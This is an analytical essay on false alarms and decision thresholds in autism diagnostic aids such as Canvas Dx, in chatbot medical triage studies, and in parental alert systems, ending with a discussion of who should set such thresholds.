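Canvas Dx, an autism diagnostic aid made by Cognoa, works this way. A parent answers questions on a phone and uploads two short videos of the child, trained analysts score the videos, and a clinician fills in another questionnaire. An algorithm combines all three and returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate". *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared its results with specialists' diagnoses in 425 children aged 18 to 72 months. The developers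 had set the thresholds to keep the PPV above 65% and the negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are right) above 85%, minimums they had agreed with the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The device gave a result for only 135 children, or 31.8%. Of its 78 positive results, 63 were right, a PPV of 80.8%. Of its 57 negative results, 56 were right, a negative predictive value of 98.3%. The trial's sensitivity of 98.4% excludes the 58 autistic children who got no result. When they are included, the device identified 63 of 122 autistic children, about half.

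Megerian and colleagues defend abstention by calculating that without it, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. They assume that the device would have been wrong about all 290 children for whom it gave no result. Random guesses would be right about some of them, so the calculation greatly exaggerates the benefit of abstaining.

All 15 children with false positives had a developmental condition other than autism, and for a third of them, one of the specialists had thought the child was autistic. The first two specialists to consider a child disagreed about autism 21% of the time, so no tool could have matched them all. A positive result was less reliable for girls (12 of 20 were autistic) than for boys (51 of 58), mainly because a smaller share of the girls who got an answer, positive or negative, were autistic.

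### Who gets an answer?

Canvas Dx has given a positive or negative result more often in later studies. In a 2025 analysis of its first 254 prescriptions, 63% of children got one, with a PPV of 92.4% and a negative predictive value of 97.6%. Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, had seven specially trained primary care doctors use it with 80 children. It gave a result for 52.5% of them, and every result matched the doctor's diagnosis. Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, reported on 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. The device gave a result for 22 of them, and 20 of those results matched the specialist's diagnosis.

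These comparisons are weaker than the original trial's. In the prescription analysis, the specialists judged each child from the same questionnaires and videos that the device had used, so the same gaps could have misled them. In the other two studies, the doctors could see the device's result before making their diagnosis, which may explain some of the agreement. Cognoa staff co-authored the papers on the original trial, the prescription analysis and the primary care study.

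The table includes the children whom the accuracy figures leave out.

| Study | Autistic, no answer | Not autistic, no answer | Not autistic, correct negative | Not autistic, false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megerian and colleagues | 58 of 122 | 232 of 303 | 56 of 303 | 15 of 303 |
| First 254 prescriptions | 28 of 139 | 66 of 115 | 40 of 115 | 9 of 115 |
| Sohl and colleagues | 8 of 48 | 30 of 32 | 2 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
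| Resnik and colleagues | 2 of 19 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

In the three larger studies, the device raised few false alarms mainly because it gave no result for most children who weren't autistic. It seldom gave these children a negative result, and in the primary care study only two families got one.

The prescription analysis also calculated what would happen at other thresholds.

| Share of children answered | Right answers | False positives | False negatives |
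|---|---|---|---|
| About 21% | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 63% (thresholds in use) | 150 | 9 | 1 |
| About 81% | 179 | 22 | 4 |

Giving an answer for 81% of the children would add 45 answers, but 16 of them would be wrong, and more than half of the extra positive results would be false alarms. The overall figure obscures this, because 179 of the 205 answers would still be right. Avoiding all ten errors made at the current thresholds would mean withholding 95 right answers. The current thresholds seem a sensible compromise, provided that the children who get no answer are properly assessed.

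### Why the figures don't apply to screening

A parent or clinician was already concerned about each of these children. The clearance in FDA (2025) covers only such children. It also lets Cognoa adjust the thresholds. In the four studies, between 29% and 68% of the children were autistic, compared with 3% of the invented group of 10,000 toddlers.

If clinics used Canvas Dx on all 10,000 children and it flagged the same shares of autistic and other children as in the original trial, it would correctly flag about 155 and wrongly flag about 480. The PPV would be 24%, compared with 80.8% in the trial. That result is slightly worse than the high cut-off discussed earlier, which found 180 autistic children with 485 false alarms.

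The true number of false alarms might be lower, because most of the trial's non-autistic children had conditions that are easy to confuse with autism. None of the 40 children without a developmental condition got a false positive, but with so few children, the real rate for this group could still be as high as about 7%.

Canvas Dx might be more useful after a positive questionnaire, while a family waits for a specialist. But it probably would not have helped the parents of the invented boy. Of the 40 children in the trial who had no developmental condition, 26 got no answer and 14 got a correct negative result.

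### What does "indeterminate" mean to a parent?

None of these studies measured how parents reacted to an indeterminate result. In the primary care study, 50 of the 54 caregivers who answered the question were satisfied with the evaluation, but the doctors had gone on to diagnose autism or rule it out for every child. Autistic children got their diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrolling, while nearby specialist centres had waits of 180 to 264 days. The device may have contributed little to this difference, because the doctors had special training and the study had no comparison group without the device. Still, an indeterminate result need not prolong the wait if the family's own doctor can settle the diagnosis.

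In all four studies, an indeterminate result lowered the estimated chance that a child had autism. The chance fell from 29% to 20% in the original trial and from 55% to 30% in the prescription analysis. A doctor could tell parents this, as long as the figures came from similar children. Without that explanation, the result may seem uninformative, and parents who may wait months for a specialist could easily assume that their child's case is unusually complicated or serious.

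Resnik and colleagues describe a newer version of the report that divides indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood. Across the 254 prescriptions, 12.5% of children in the low group were autistic, compared with 32.6% in the moderate group and 56.3% in the high group. In the data the developers used to define the groups, the shares were 5%, 25% and 35%. Parents of children in the low and high groups have very different reasons to worry, so they should not get the same message.

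Clinics should not treat "indeterminate" as a pass. In the original trial, doing so would have missed 58 of the 122 autistic children, in addition to the one who got a negative result. Even a 12.5% chance is above both break-even chances worked out earlier, 4.8% and 9.1%. Further assessment would also have been worthwhile for other reasons, since 91% of the children with indeterminate results in the trial had some developmental condition.

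The result was less useful to doctors, who still had to assess the difficult cases themselves. In indeterminate cases, four of the seven doctors in the primary care study said they were unlikely to recommend the device in place of further direct observation.

### Asking more questions before telling anyone

The M-CHAT-R/F has a similar middle band, scores of 3 to 7, which *Validation of the Updated (March 2025) Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* calls the "grey zone". Its follow-up interview is for parents of children in this band. Interviewing them is better than only abstaining, because their answers can distinguish between children whom the first score could not.

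The study of 11,190 children at routine visits shows why the middle band needs this second stage. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* reports that 20 of the 46 children with high scores were autistic, compared with only 13 of the 413 with moderate scores, or about 3%. This is below the 4.8% break-even chance, so on those values a moderate score alone would not justify telling parents that their child may be autistic.

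*Screening for autism spectrum disorders* reports that adding a telephone interview raised the PPV from 36% to 74% in an earlier study by Kleinman and colleagues. The interview helped less in Guayaquil, Ecuador, where *Autism Detection in Early Childhood (ADEC) in a Low-Income Spanish-Speaking Population* found that it confirmed 55 of the 63 children flagged by the questionnaire. Only 23 children in the study were autistic, so at least 32 of the confirmed flags were wrong. The interview corrects misunderstandings about what a child does, but it can't help much if the parents describe the behaviour accurately and the child has a different condition.

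Many clinics lose the benefit by skipping the interview. In Philadelphia, most of the children who should have had one did not, even though the questions were in the electronic record. Wallis and colleagues found that trainee doctors did the interview for 66% of the children who needed it and senior doctors for 39%. They think clinicians used it mainly when they already suspected a false alarm. If so, the interview would have cleared a smaller share of the children who missed it than of those who had it.

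Software could fix much of this without AI. *Promoting early autism detection and intervention in underserved communities* describes a web version of the checklist that automatically asks parents the follow-up questions when the first score is high enough, then sends the result to the doctor. In *Autism screening at 18 months of age*, which screened 11,876 children, online prompts and help from research assistants left only 23 positive questionnaires without a completed interview.

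Asking the follow-up questions straight away could also spare parents a worrying phone call, though it would not have cleared the invented boy, who still screened positive after his interview. A second stage can wrongly clear an autistic child, and a parent who misreads a question on a screen may misread the follow-up questions too.

### Telling a doctor first

Some AI models estimate a child's chance of autism from existing health records, without needing answers from parents. In *Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences*, Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues (2026) asked how such a tool should deliver its results. The researchers, most of them at Duke University, observed toddler check-ups and interviewed 8 clinicians and 20 caregivers.

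The clinicians wanted to see the result, the reasons for it and a suggested next step when they opened the child's record before the visit. The caregivers wanted the clinician to tell them the result during the visit, so that they could ask questions, and they wanted written information to take home. Both groups wanted to know which parts of the record contributed to the estimate. The clinicians also complained that current questionnaires exaggerate the risk of delay and worry parents unnecessarily.

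Emovon and colleagues suggest interrupting the clinician only for high-confidence predictions and showing weaker ones in the record without an alert. The tool would then have one threshold for showing a prediction and a higher one for interrupting, and the clinician would decide what to tell the family. This makes particular sense for very early predictions. They cite a model with an AUC of 0.76 when babies are 30 days old. A specialist couldn't confirm or rule out autism until long after that, so parents who learned of a flag at that age might have well over a year to worry about it.

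The study records what people said they wanted from a tool they had not used, so it can't show whether this design would reduce false alarms or distress. Doctors could also easily ignore a quiet note, and those in Philadelphia often failed to refer children even after an openly positive screen. When a doctor does pass on a flag, it may shock parents more than a questionnaire result would, because they have answered no questions about their child's behaviour.

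### Do doctors catch the tool's mistakes?

Having a doctor review the tool's result before the family hears it protects parents only if the doctor can tell when the tool is wrong. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians and trainees to read four children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software highlighted possible signs of autism and suggested a conclusion.

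When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision in 0 of 4 cases and fully trained clinicians in 4 of 6. When it was right, trainees made the right decision in 11 of 16 cases and trained clinicians in 9 of 16. Overall, participants were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One record included a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion made the wrong decision. Three of the six who read the same record without the software also got it wrong, so the software did not necessarily cause the errors. These numbers are far too small to estimate how often doctors would pass on a false alarm, but they give little reason to rely on inexperienced doctors to stop one.

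*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that tested whether hiding an AI's mistakes helps. In it, 259 American clinicians read about hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or some combination of these. They assessed three cases without AI, then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The researchers used selective prediction for the other group, which means withholding predictions that are likely to do harm. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

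The results below cover only the conditions whose predictions the researchers hid from the second group, nearly all of which were wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI was deferring | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about its usual level. But clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, even though all of them had confirmed that deferral did not mean the patient was well. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions whose predictions they could still see. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in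 their practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was not designed to compare these groups.

The experiment may not apply directly to Canvas Dx, which gives one result about one condition, so an indeterminate result leaves no other predictions to distract the doctor. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, people saw either the AI's whole answer or nothing, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Even so, developers should not assume that doctors will treat a child with an indeterminate result exactly as they would have without the tool. An indeterminate result needs a specific next step, such as a follow-up interview or a referral.

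### Testing the same child again

False alarms accumulate when a clinic tests the same children repeatedly, for example at 18 and 24 months, and acts on any positive result. If a test wrongly flags 5% of children without autism each time, and the errors on different occasions are unrelated, two tests will wrongly flag 9.75% of them at least once, and five tests about 23%.

Repeating a test also finds more autistic children. The table shows the expected results if clinics tested the 10,000 toddlers at the high cut-off, which flags 60% of the 300 autistic children and 5% of the others.

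| Rule | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 180 | 485 |
| Two tests, flag if either is positive | 252 | 946 |
| Two tests, flag only if both are positive | 108 | 24 |

Requiring two positive results nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses 72 more children than a single test does and makes the other families wait for the second test. Neither rule would work quite like this in practice, because the errors on the two tests are related. A parent who misunderstands a question at 18 months may misunderstand it again at 24 months, and a child who was late to talk may still be behind. If the second result always matched the first, both rules would give the same numbers as one test. The real figures should lie between those numbers and the ones given here.

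The problem could be worse for a model that runs whenever someone updates a child's record. Over ten runs with independent errors, a model with a 5% false alarm rate per run would wrongly flag about 40% of non-autistic children at least once. To keep that total at 5%, developers would have to set a threshold that wrongly flags only about 0.5% of them per run, and each run would then miss more autistic children.

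Combining old and new information into a single estimate is better than treating each result as a fresh test. A worrying answer at 18 months would then count for less if the child was pointing and sharing toys at 24 months. The number of false alarms could still grow each time the model ran. But if its estimates stayed accurate and it flagged children when they first reached a 9.1% threshold, at least 9.1% of those flagged would be autistic, however often it ran.

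## What thresholds do chatbots apply when they give health warnings?

Chatbots that answer health questions also apply thresholds, but these are usually unstated and differ widely between models. In most of the recent tests, chatbots recommended urgent care too readily, though in one well-known test a chatbot told about half of the emergency patients to see a doctor in the next day or two. The alerts that some chatbots send to a teenager's parents also depend on a threshold, which the companies have described only in words.

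### Finding a threshold nobody has stated

Researchers can locate a chatbot's threshold by giving it increasingly worrying cases and seeing where its advice changes. For the invented boy, the first message might say only that he ignores his name while playing. The second might add that he never points at things to show them to people, and the third that he has stopped using words he once knew. If the chatbot suggests waiting after the first message and seeing a doctor after the second, its threshold lies between them.

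In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) estimated the balance between false alarms and missed cases implied by models' advice on medical emergencies. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency department. If a model says yes whenever its estimate is above 9%, the break-even formula implies that missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

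The researchers calculated the single ratio that best fitted each model's decisions. The resulting rule generally matched 80% to 100% of those decisions, so a threshold describes the models' behaviour fairly well, even if the models don't actually calculate one.

### Do chatbots err towards alarm or calm?

The cases in that study came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues varied each of 60 clinician-written patient descriptions in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

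In cases with only one correct answer, the tool sometimes recommended too little care and sometimes too much. In 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home (65%), it recommended seeing a doctor, though never going to the emergency department.

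The 52% comes from 64 responses to four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so it is not a general rate of missed emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool missed none of the emergencies in 128 further responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook conditions.

Two other results matter more for parents. When the description of a non-urgent patient contained only symptoms, the advice was too urgent 95% of the time, compared with 34% when the description included examination or test results. Parents asking about a toddler's speech will seldom have any results to include. In borderline cases, the advice changed 13% of the time when the message included someone else's opinion and 3% of the time when it didn't. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, so a mother who mentions that her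 own mother thinks boys talk late might get less urgent advice than if she had left that out.

The apparent threshold also depends on how the chatbot has to answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original descriptions to six other models. On the four emergency descriptions, the models' advice counted as too calm 17% of the time with the original instructions. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

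Many of the free answers were conditional. For the diabetes case without test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar at once, getting seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the reading was high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring recorded this plan as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also doubted that the asthma case needed the emergency department. The true threshold may therefore be lower than the 50% suggests. Across all 60 cases, 37% of the free answers asked the patient at least one question. Such questions could clear up a false alarm, much as the M-CHAT interview does, but a test with only one message can't measure that.

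Chatbots showed a much clearer tendency towards alarm on mental health questions. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 112 invented cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough for 5.5% of emergencies, and care that was too urgent for 54% of routine cases and 80% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Of all their mistakes, 97% were towards more urgent care.

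The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in their thresholds. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms, the same trade-off as in screening. Asking them how sure they were would not have helped much, because they reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including every missed emergency.

Chatbots don't lean towards alarm on every subject. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three newer chatbots answered questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 was too calm about as often as it was too urgent (4.7% and 5.3% of answers). The other two were more often too calm than too urgent: 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases, the share of answers that were too calm ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22%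 for Grok 4.1.

### Telling a chatbot what each mistake costs

If two chatbots rank patients equally well but set different thresholds, changing the instructions might be enough to correct the chatbot with the worse threshold. Yamin and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek models, each at three levels of reasoning (how much working a model does before it answers). Their main analysis used 576 of the varied cases, including the same 64 emergencies. They left out cases in which the doctors thought the emergency department and an appointment within 48 hours could both be right.

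All the models gave probability estimates that ranked these cases well, with an AUC of at least 0.95. But their decisions varied when they weren't told how harmful each kind of error would be. ChatGPT Health had found 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. The other models the paper highlights found 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department.

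Those false-alarm rates would matter a great deal for a chatbot used by the general public. If 10 of 1,000 users had an emergency, a chatbot with those rates would find nine or ten of the emergencies and raise about 119 to 277 false alarms. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because the test included many difficult cases and most users' questions are probably more straightforward.

The researchers then added the cost of each mistake to the prompt. In one version, they assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and told the model to choose the decision with the lower expected cost. They used seven cost ratios, from 100 to 1 in favour of catching emergencies to 100 to 1 in favour of avoiding unnecessary visits.

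GPT-5-mini reportedly ran ChatGPT Health. With a ratio of five or ten to one, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, and unnecessary referrals did not increase. In a larger set of 1,248 cases, where borderline cases were counted as emergencies, the share rose by about 30% and unnecessary referrals rose slightly.

Lowering a threshold usually adds false alarms, so if a chatbot could find more emergencies without adding any, that suggests its threshold may not be the only problem. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this about ChatGPT Health, which found fewer emergencies than it could have at the same false-alarm rate by following GPT-5-mini's probability estimates. They also couldn't test that version of ChatGPT Health itself, because it was no longer available and OpenAI had not published its instructions.

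Models differed in how closely their thresholds followed the stated costs. With reasoning, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed them closely across most of the range of cost ratios. Without it, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds, however much the prompt changed. The Claude models adjusted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the most extreme ratios. Stating the threshold as a probability instead of a cost ratio gave similar results.

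Alternatively, the model can supply only a probability, and a separate rule can refer everyone above a fixed threshold. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the researchers searched for each model's threshold instead of taking it from the formula. They chose the one that gave the lowest total cost when they compared the model's referrals with the doctors' judgements.

A threshold applied outside the model can correct for estimates that are consistently too high or too low, and it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction about the relative harm of false alarms and missed cases. However, the researchers chose each threshold using the same cases on which they judged it, so no other fixed threshold could have done better on those cases. They have not shown that this approach would beat a good prompt with new patients. They suggest that a hospital could choose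 a threshold using a modest number of its own reviewed cases, then either apply it outside the model or put the equivalent ratio of harms in the prompt.

The same approach could work for parents' questions about development, but the threshold would probably be lower and harder to set accurately. At the 4.8% threshold calculated earlier for autism, a model that estimates a 5% chance when the true chance is 2% would raise many unnecessary alarms. An error of three percentage points would hardly matter if the threshold were 50%.

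### Can chatbots tell autism from other conditions?

When chatbots read case reports of older children, they missed autism more often than they wrongly diagnosed it. *An in-silico comparative cross-sectional diagnostic-accuracy study evaluating artificial intelligence platforms* (Serbaya, Surbaya and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI platforms on 20 published case reports with the diagnoses removed. Ten of the children were autistic, four had ADHD, and the rest had anxiety, depression, delayed speech or selective mutism (in which a child who can speak stays silent in some situations). The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority answer.

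| Platform | Autistic children identified, out of 10 | Other children wrongly called autistic, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Doctronic | 7 | 1 |
| Jenova | 10 | 1 |
| August | 7 | 3 |

The last three are health tools, and as a group they were no more accurate than the general chatbots. Each column covers only ten children, so even Gemini's perfect score is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 31%.

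Some of the non-autistic children had signs that overlap with autism, which made the test harder. The four-year-old with delayed speech, for example, made poor eye contact, seldom imitated people and had trouble joining in play. In other ways the test was easier than answering a parent's question, because clinicians had written up each case in detail and some of the published reports, with their diagnoses, may have been in the models' training data.

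The study also provides little evidence of when a chatbot would warn a parent. The task was to name the most likely diagnosis, so a child with a 45% chance of ADHD and a 40% chance of autism would count as having ADHD. A parent would still want to know about the 40% chance of autism. GPT-5.2 missed four autistic children when it had to name one diagnosis, but it might well have recommended an assessment for all four. To find the threshold for a warning, researchers would need graded messages in parents' own words, including many about toddlers who are developing normally.

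### Alerts to a teenager's parents

Some chatbots now warn someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how ChatGPT alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents. The company accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, but thinks this is better than staying silent.

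OpenAI has since expanded the alerts. Its current help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, adds signs of disordered eating, which trained reviewers also check, and cases where the company deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A July 2026 update to *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean page for the original announcement, describes the violence alerts as narrow and not meant to cover, for example, fiction, gaming or general anger.

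Meta uses two thresholds. For Instagram searches, Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) sets the threshold at "a few searches within a short period of time" for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Meta says it analysed how people search and consulted experts, and that too many unnecessary alerts would make the alerts less useful. For conversations with its chatbot, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for clear references to self-harm, even subtle ones. A person reviews every flagged chat, and if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. Meta admits that some alerts will have no real cause and that receiving an alert may be distressing.

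None of these company pages gives the share of alerts that were false or of distressed teenagers whom the systems missed. Even software that is rarely wrong could raise many false alarms. If 1 in 100 of a million linked teenagers were at serious risk, and the software flagged 90% of them and 1% of the others, it would flag 9,000 teenagers correctly and 9,900 wrongly. Reviewers could then stop many of the 9,900 false alarms, though fewer if they send an alert in every ambiguous case. They would never see the 1,000 at-risk teenagers whom the software missed.

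The available outside evidence is about missed alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, reports that no parent alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

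The test produced two alerts from 450 prompts, but not every prompt necessarily called for one, so these figures don't give a detection rate. According to OpenAI's help page, alerts may not start until a few hours after parents link the accounts, which could explain some of the missing alerts if the testers started sooner. But a parent would not expect that delay, and a teenager might link the accounts during a crisis.

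### When the person told is not the person flagged

A wrong autism flag might frighten a toddler's parents, but the toddler doesn't know that anyone has discussed him. A false alarm about a teenager can frighten her parents and also harm her, because she loses some privacy and may face questions or punishment. If her parents hear about a bleak song lyric she was writing, she may stop confiding in the chatbot, and perhaps in them. Other teenagers who know about the alerts may keep quiet too, so the harm could extend to people the system never flags.

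Parents who get an alert from ChatGPT may also find it harder to rule out a false alarm than parents whose toddler is flagged for autism. A specialist can examine a toddler and say that he isn't autistic, but ChatGPT's alert doesn't include the conversation, and a teenager who says she is fine may be hiding her distress. Sending parents the transcript might help them recognize some false alarms, but it would take away more of her privacy.

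Even a correct alert can do harm if it goes to a parent who is contributing to the child's distress. A boy may be in despair because his father hits him, or because he is gay and his parents would throw him out. For most families, the chance of preventing a suicide still justifies a much lower threshold for a suicide alert than for an autism flag. But the benefit depends on who receives the alert, and the software may have very little information about that person.

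A lack of alerts can also mislead parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute worries that ChatGPT's safeguards could give them "false confidence". A mother who has linked her account to her son's and received no alerts for six months may take this as evidence that he is well, and ask him less often how he is.

Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year based on posts on its platforms. A false alarm could bring strangers to the user's door, so contacting emergency services needs stronger evidence than messaging a parent, unless waiting for that evidence would take too long.

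Adults who use ChatGPT have more control over who is alerted about them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user choose one person, who must agree to the role. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to complete within an hour. A similar warning might let a teenager explain a song lyric before it frightens her parents. It might also lead a teenager in real danger to unlink her account from her parents', who would be told about the unlinking but get no further alerts.

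## Who should choose the threshold?

A public body that includes autistic people and parents should set a range for how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra child found, and clinics should choose a cut-off within that range. Working out how often a test will make each mistake takes technical expertise, but no profession has special authority on how bad a false alarm is compared with missing a child. At present, manufacturers, expert panels and individual doctors make most of these choices, often without explaining how they weighed the two errors.

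### Why facts alone can't settle it

Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century that deciding how much evidence is enough involves a value judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because no hypothesis is ever completely verified, anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

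The break-even formula also requires a value judgement. Research can estimate a child's chance of having the condition, but comparing H, the harm of a false alarm, with B, the benefit of a correct flag, also depends on how much people mind each outcome. Rudner worried most about scientists who make such judgements without noticing. He quotes an acknowledgement in a statistics textbook that the usual standards of significance became established in practice without much theoretical justification. The same is true of AI developers' habit of flagging anyone with an estimated chance of 50% or more.

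Scientists also make value judgements before there is any threshold to set. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists risk harmful errors when they choose their methods and describe their data, as well as when they draw conclusions. Her example is animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. A stricter standard of statistical significance makes scientists less likely to blame a chemical for cancers it didn't cause, but more likely to miss cancers it did cause.

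Developers of autism tools make similar choices. SenseToKnow's developers calculated the tool's specificity without the 98 toddlers who had other delays, and the Ontario team trained its model on records that identified only about half of autistic children. A clinic that later picks a cut-off from the published figures relies on these decisions and may not know about them.

### Could developers just report the probability?

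One answer is that developers should report each child's probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them. A scientist can't know how bad a mistake would be without knowing what people will do with the result. For example, we might be confident enough that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus to give it to monkeys but not to children, and testing the batch doesn't show which of them will get it.

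This argument fits screening well. With the values used earlier, a 3% chance of autism justifies a follow-up phone call but not a referral. A developer may not know which a clinic will offer, or how long its families wait for a specialist. If the tool reports probabilities, a clinic with a short queue can flag more children than a clinic with a year's wait. Software that shows only "positive" or "negative" applies the same threshold to both.

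However, reporting probabilities doesn't remove the value judgements. Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is faulty but defends his conclusion, partly by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. The newer Canvas Dx report, for example, sorts indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood. Somebody had to decide where "low" ends, and that decision affects how much parents worry.

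A probability can also frighten people. In the invented group of 10,000 toddlers, the average child has a 3% chance of having autism. If a clinic sent every family its child's figure, many parents would learn only that their child's chance was close to average or below it, but some would start to wonder about autism for the first time. The clinic would therefore still need a threshold for deciding whether to send a family the figure.

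Birch (2023), in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, discusses an even harder case. Some patients with brain injuries seem unresponsive, but AI analysis of their brain activity suggests that they are responding to spoken commands. Many of these positive results are false, and Birch argues that telling families the raw error rates may confuse, alarm and mislead them. He would instead treat each result as evidence of a certain strength, combine it with what doctors know about the patient, and describe the resulting probability in standard terms. A similar procedure would help a paediatrician explain a flag to parents, but it doesn't settle which parents should get one.

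### Manufacturers under a regulator

Manufacturers know their tools best and have the data to predict what a new threshold would do. A regulator can check their work before any family gets a result. But manufacturers can make very different choices, even for the same disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares two products that look for eye damage caused by diabetes. One had a false-positive rate of 31.0% and missed 0.7% of cases, while the other had a false-positive rate of 5.2% and missed 10.6%.

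Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The first product would raise about 232 more false alarms than the second and find about ten more cases, or roughly 23 additional false alarms for each extra case. Some people would accept this trade-off and others would not, but patients get whichever one came with the software their clinic bought.

In April 2025 the FDA approved a plan that lets Cognoa adjust the thresholds of Canvas Dx as new data come in, without applying for a new clearance each time. The company can also retrain the model and add new questions for parents, video analysts or clinicians. It must test each change as the plan specifies, and a significant change outside the plan needs a new application. The stated aim of adjusting the thresholds is to give more children a positive or negative result while keeping the PPV and the negative predictive value at least as high as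 before.

Those two measures show how far a doctor can trust the device's results, but they don't limit the number of false alarms. In the original trial, 15 of the 78 positive results were wrong. If new thresholds produced 120 positive results in the same children and the PPV stayed the same, about 23 would be wrong. The device would also identify 34 more autistic children, so the change would probably be worthwhile. But the company could meet its targets without considering the effect on the eight extra families who would get a false alarm.

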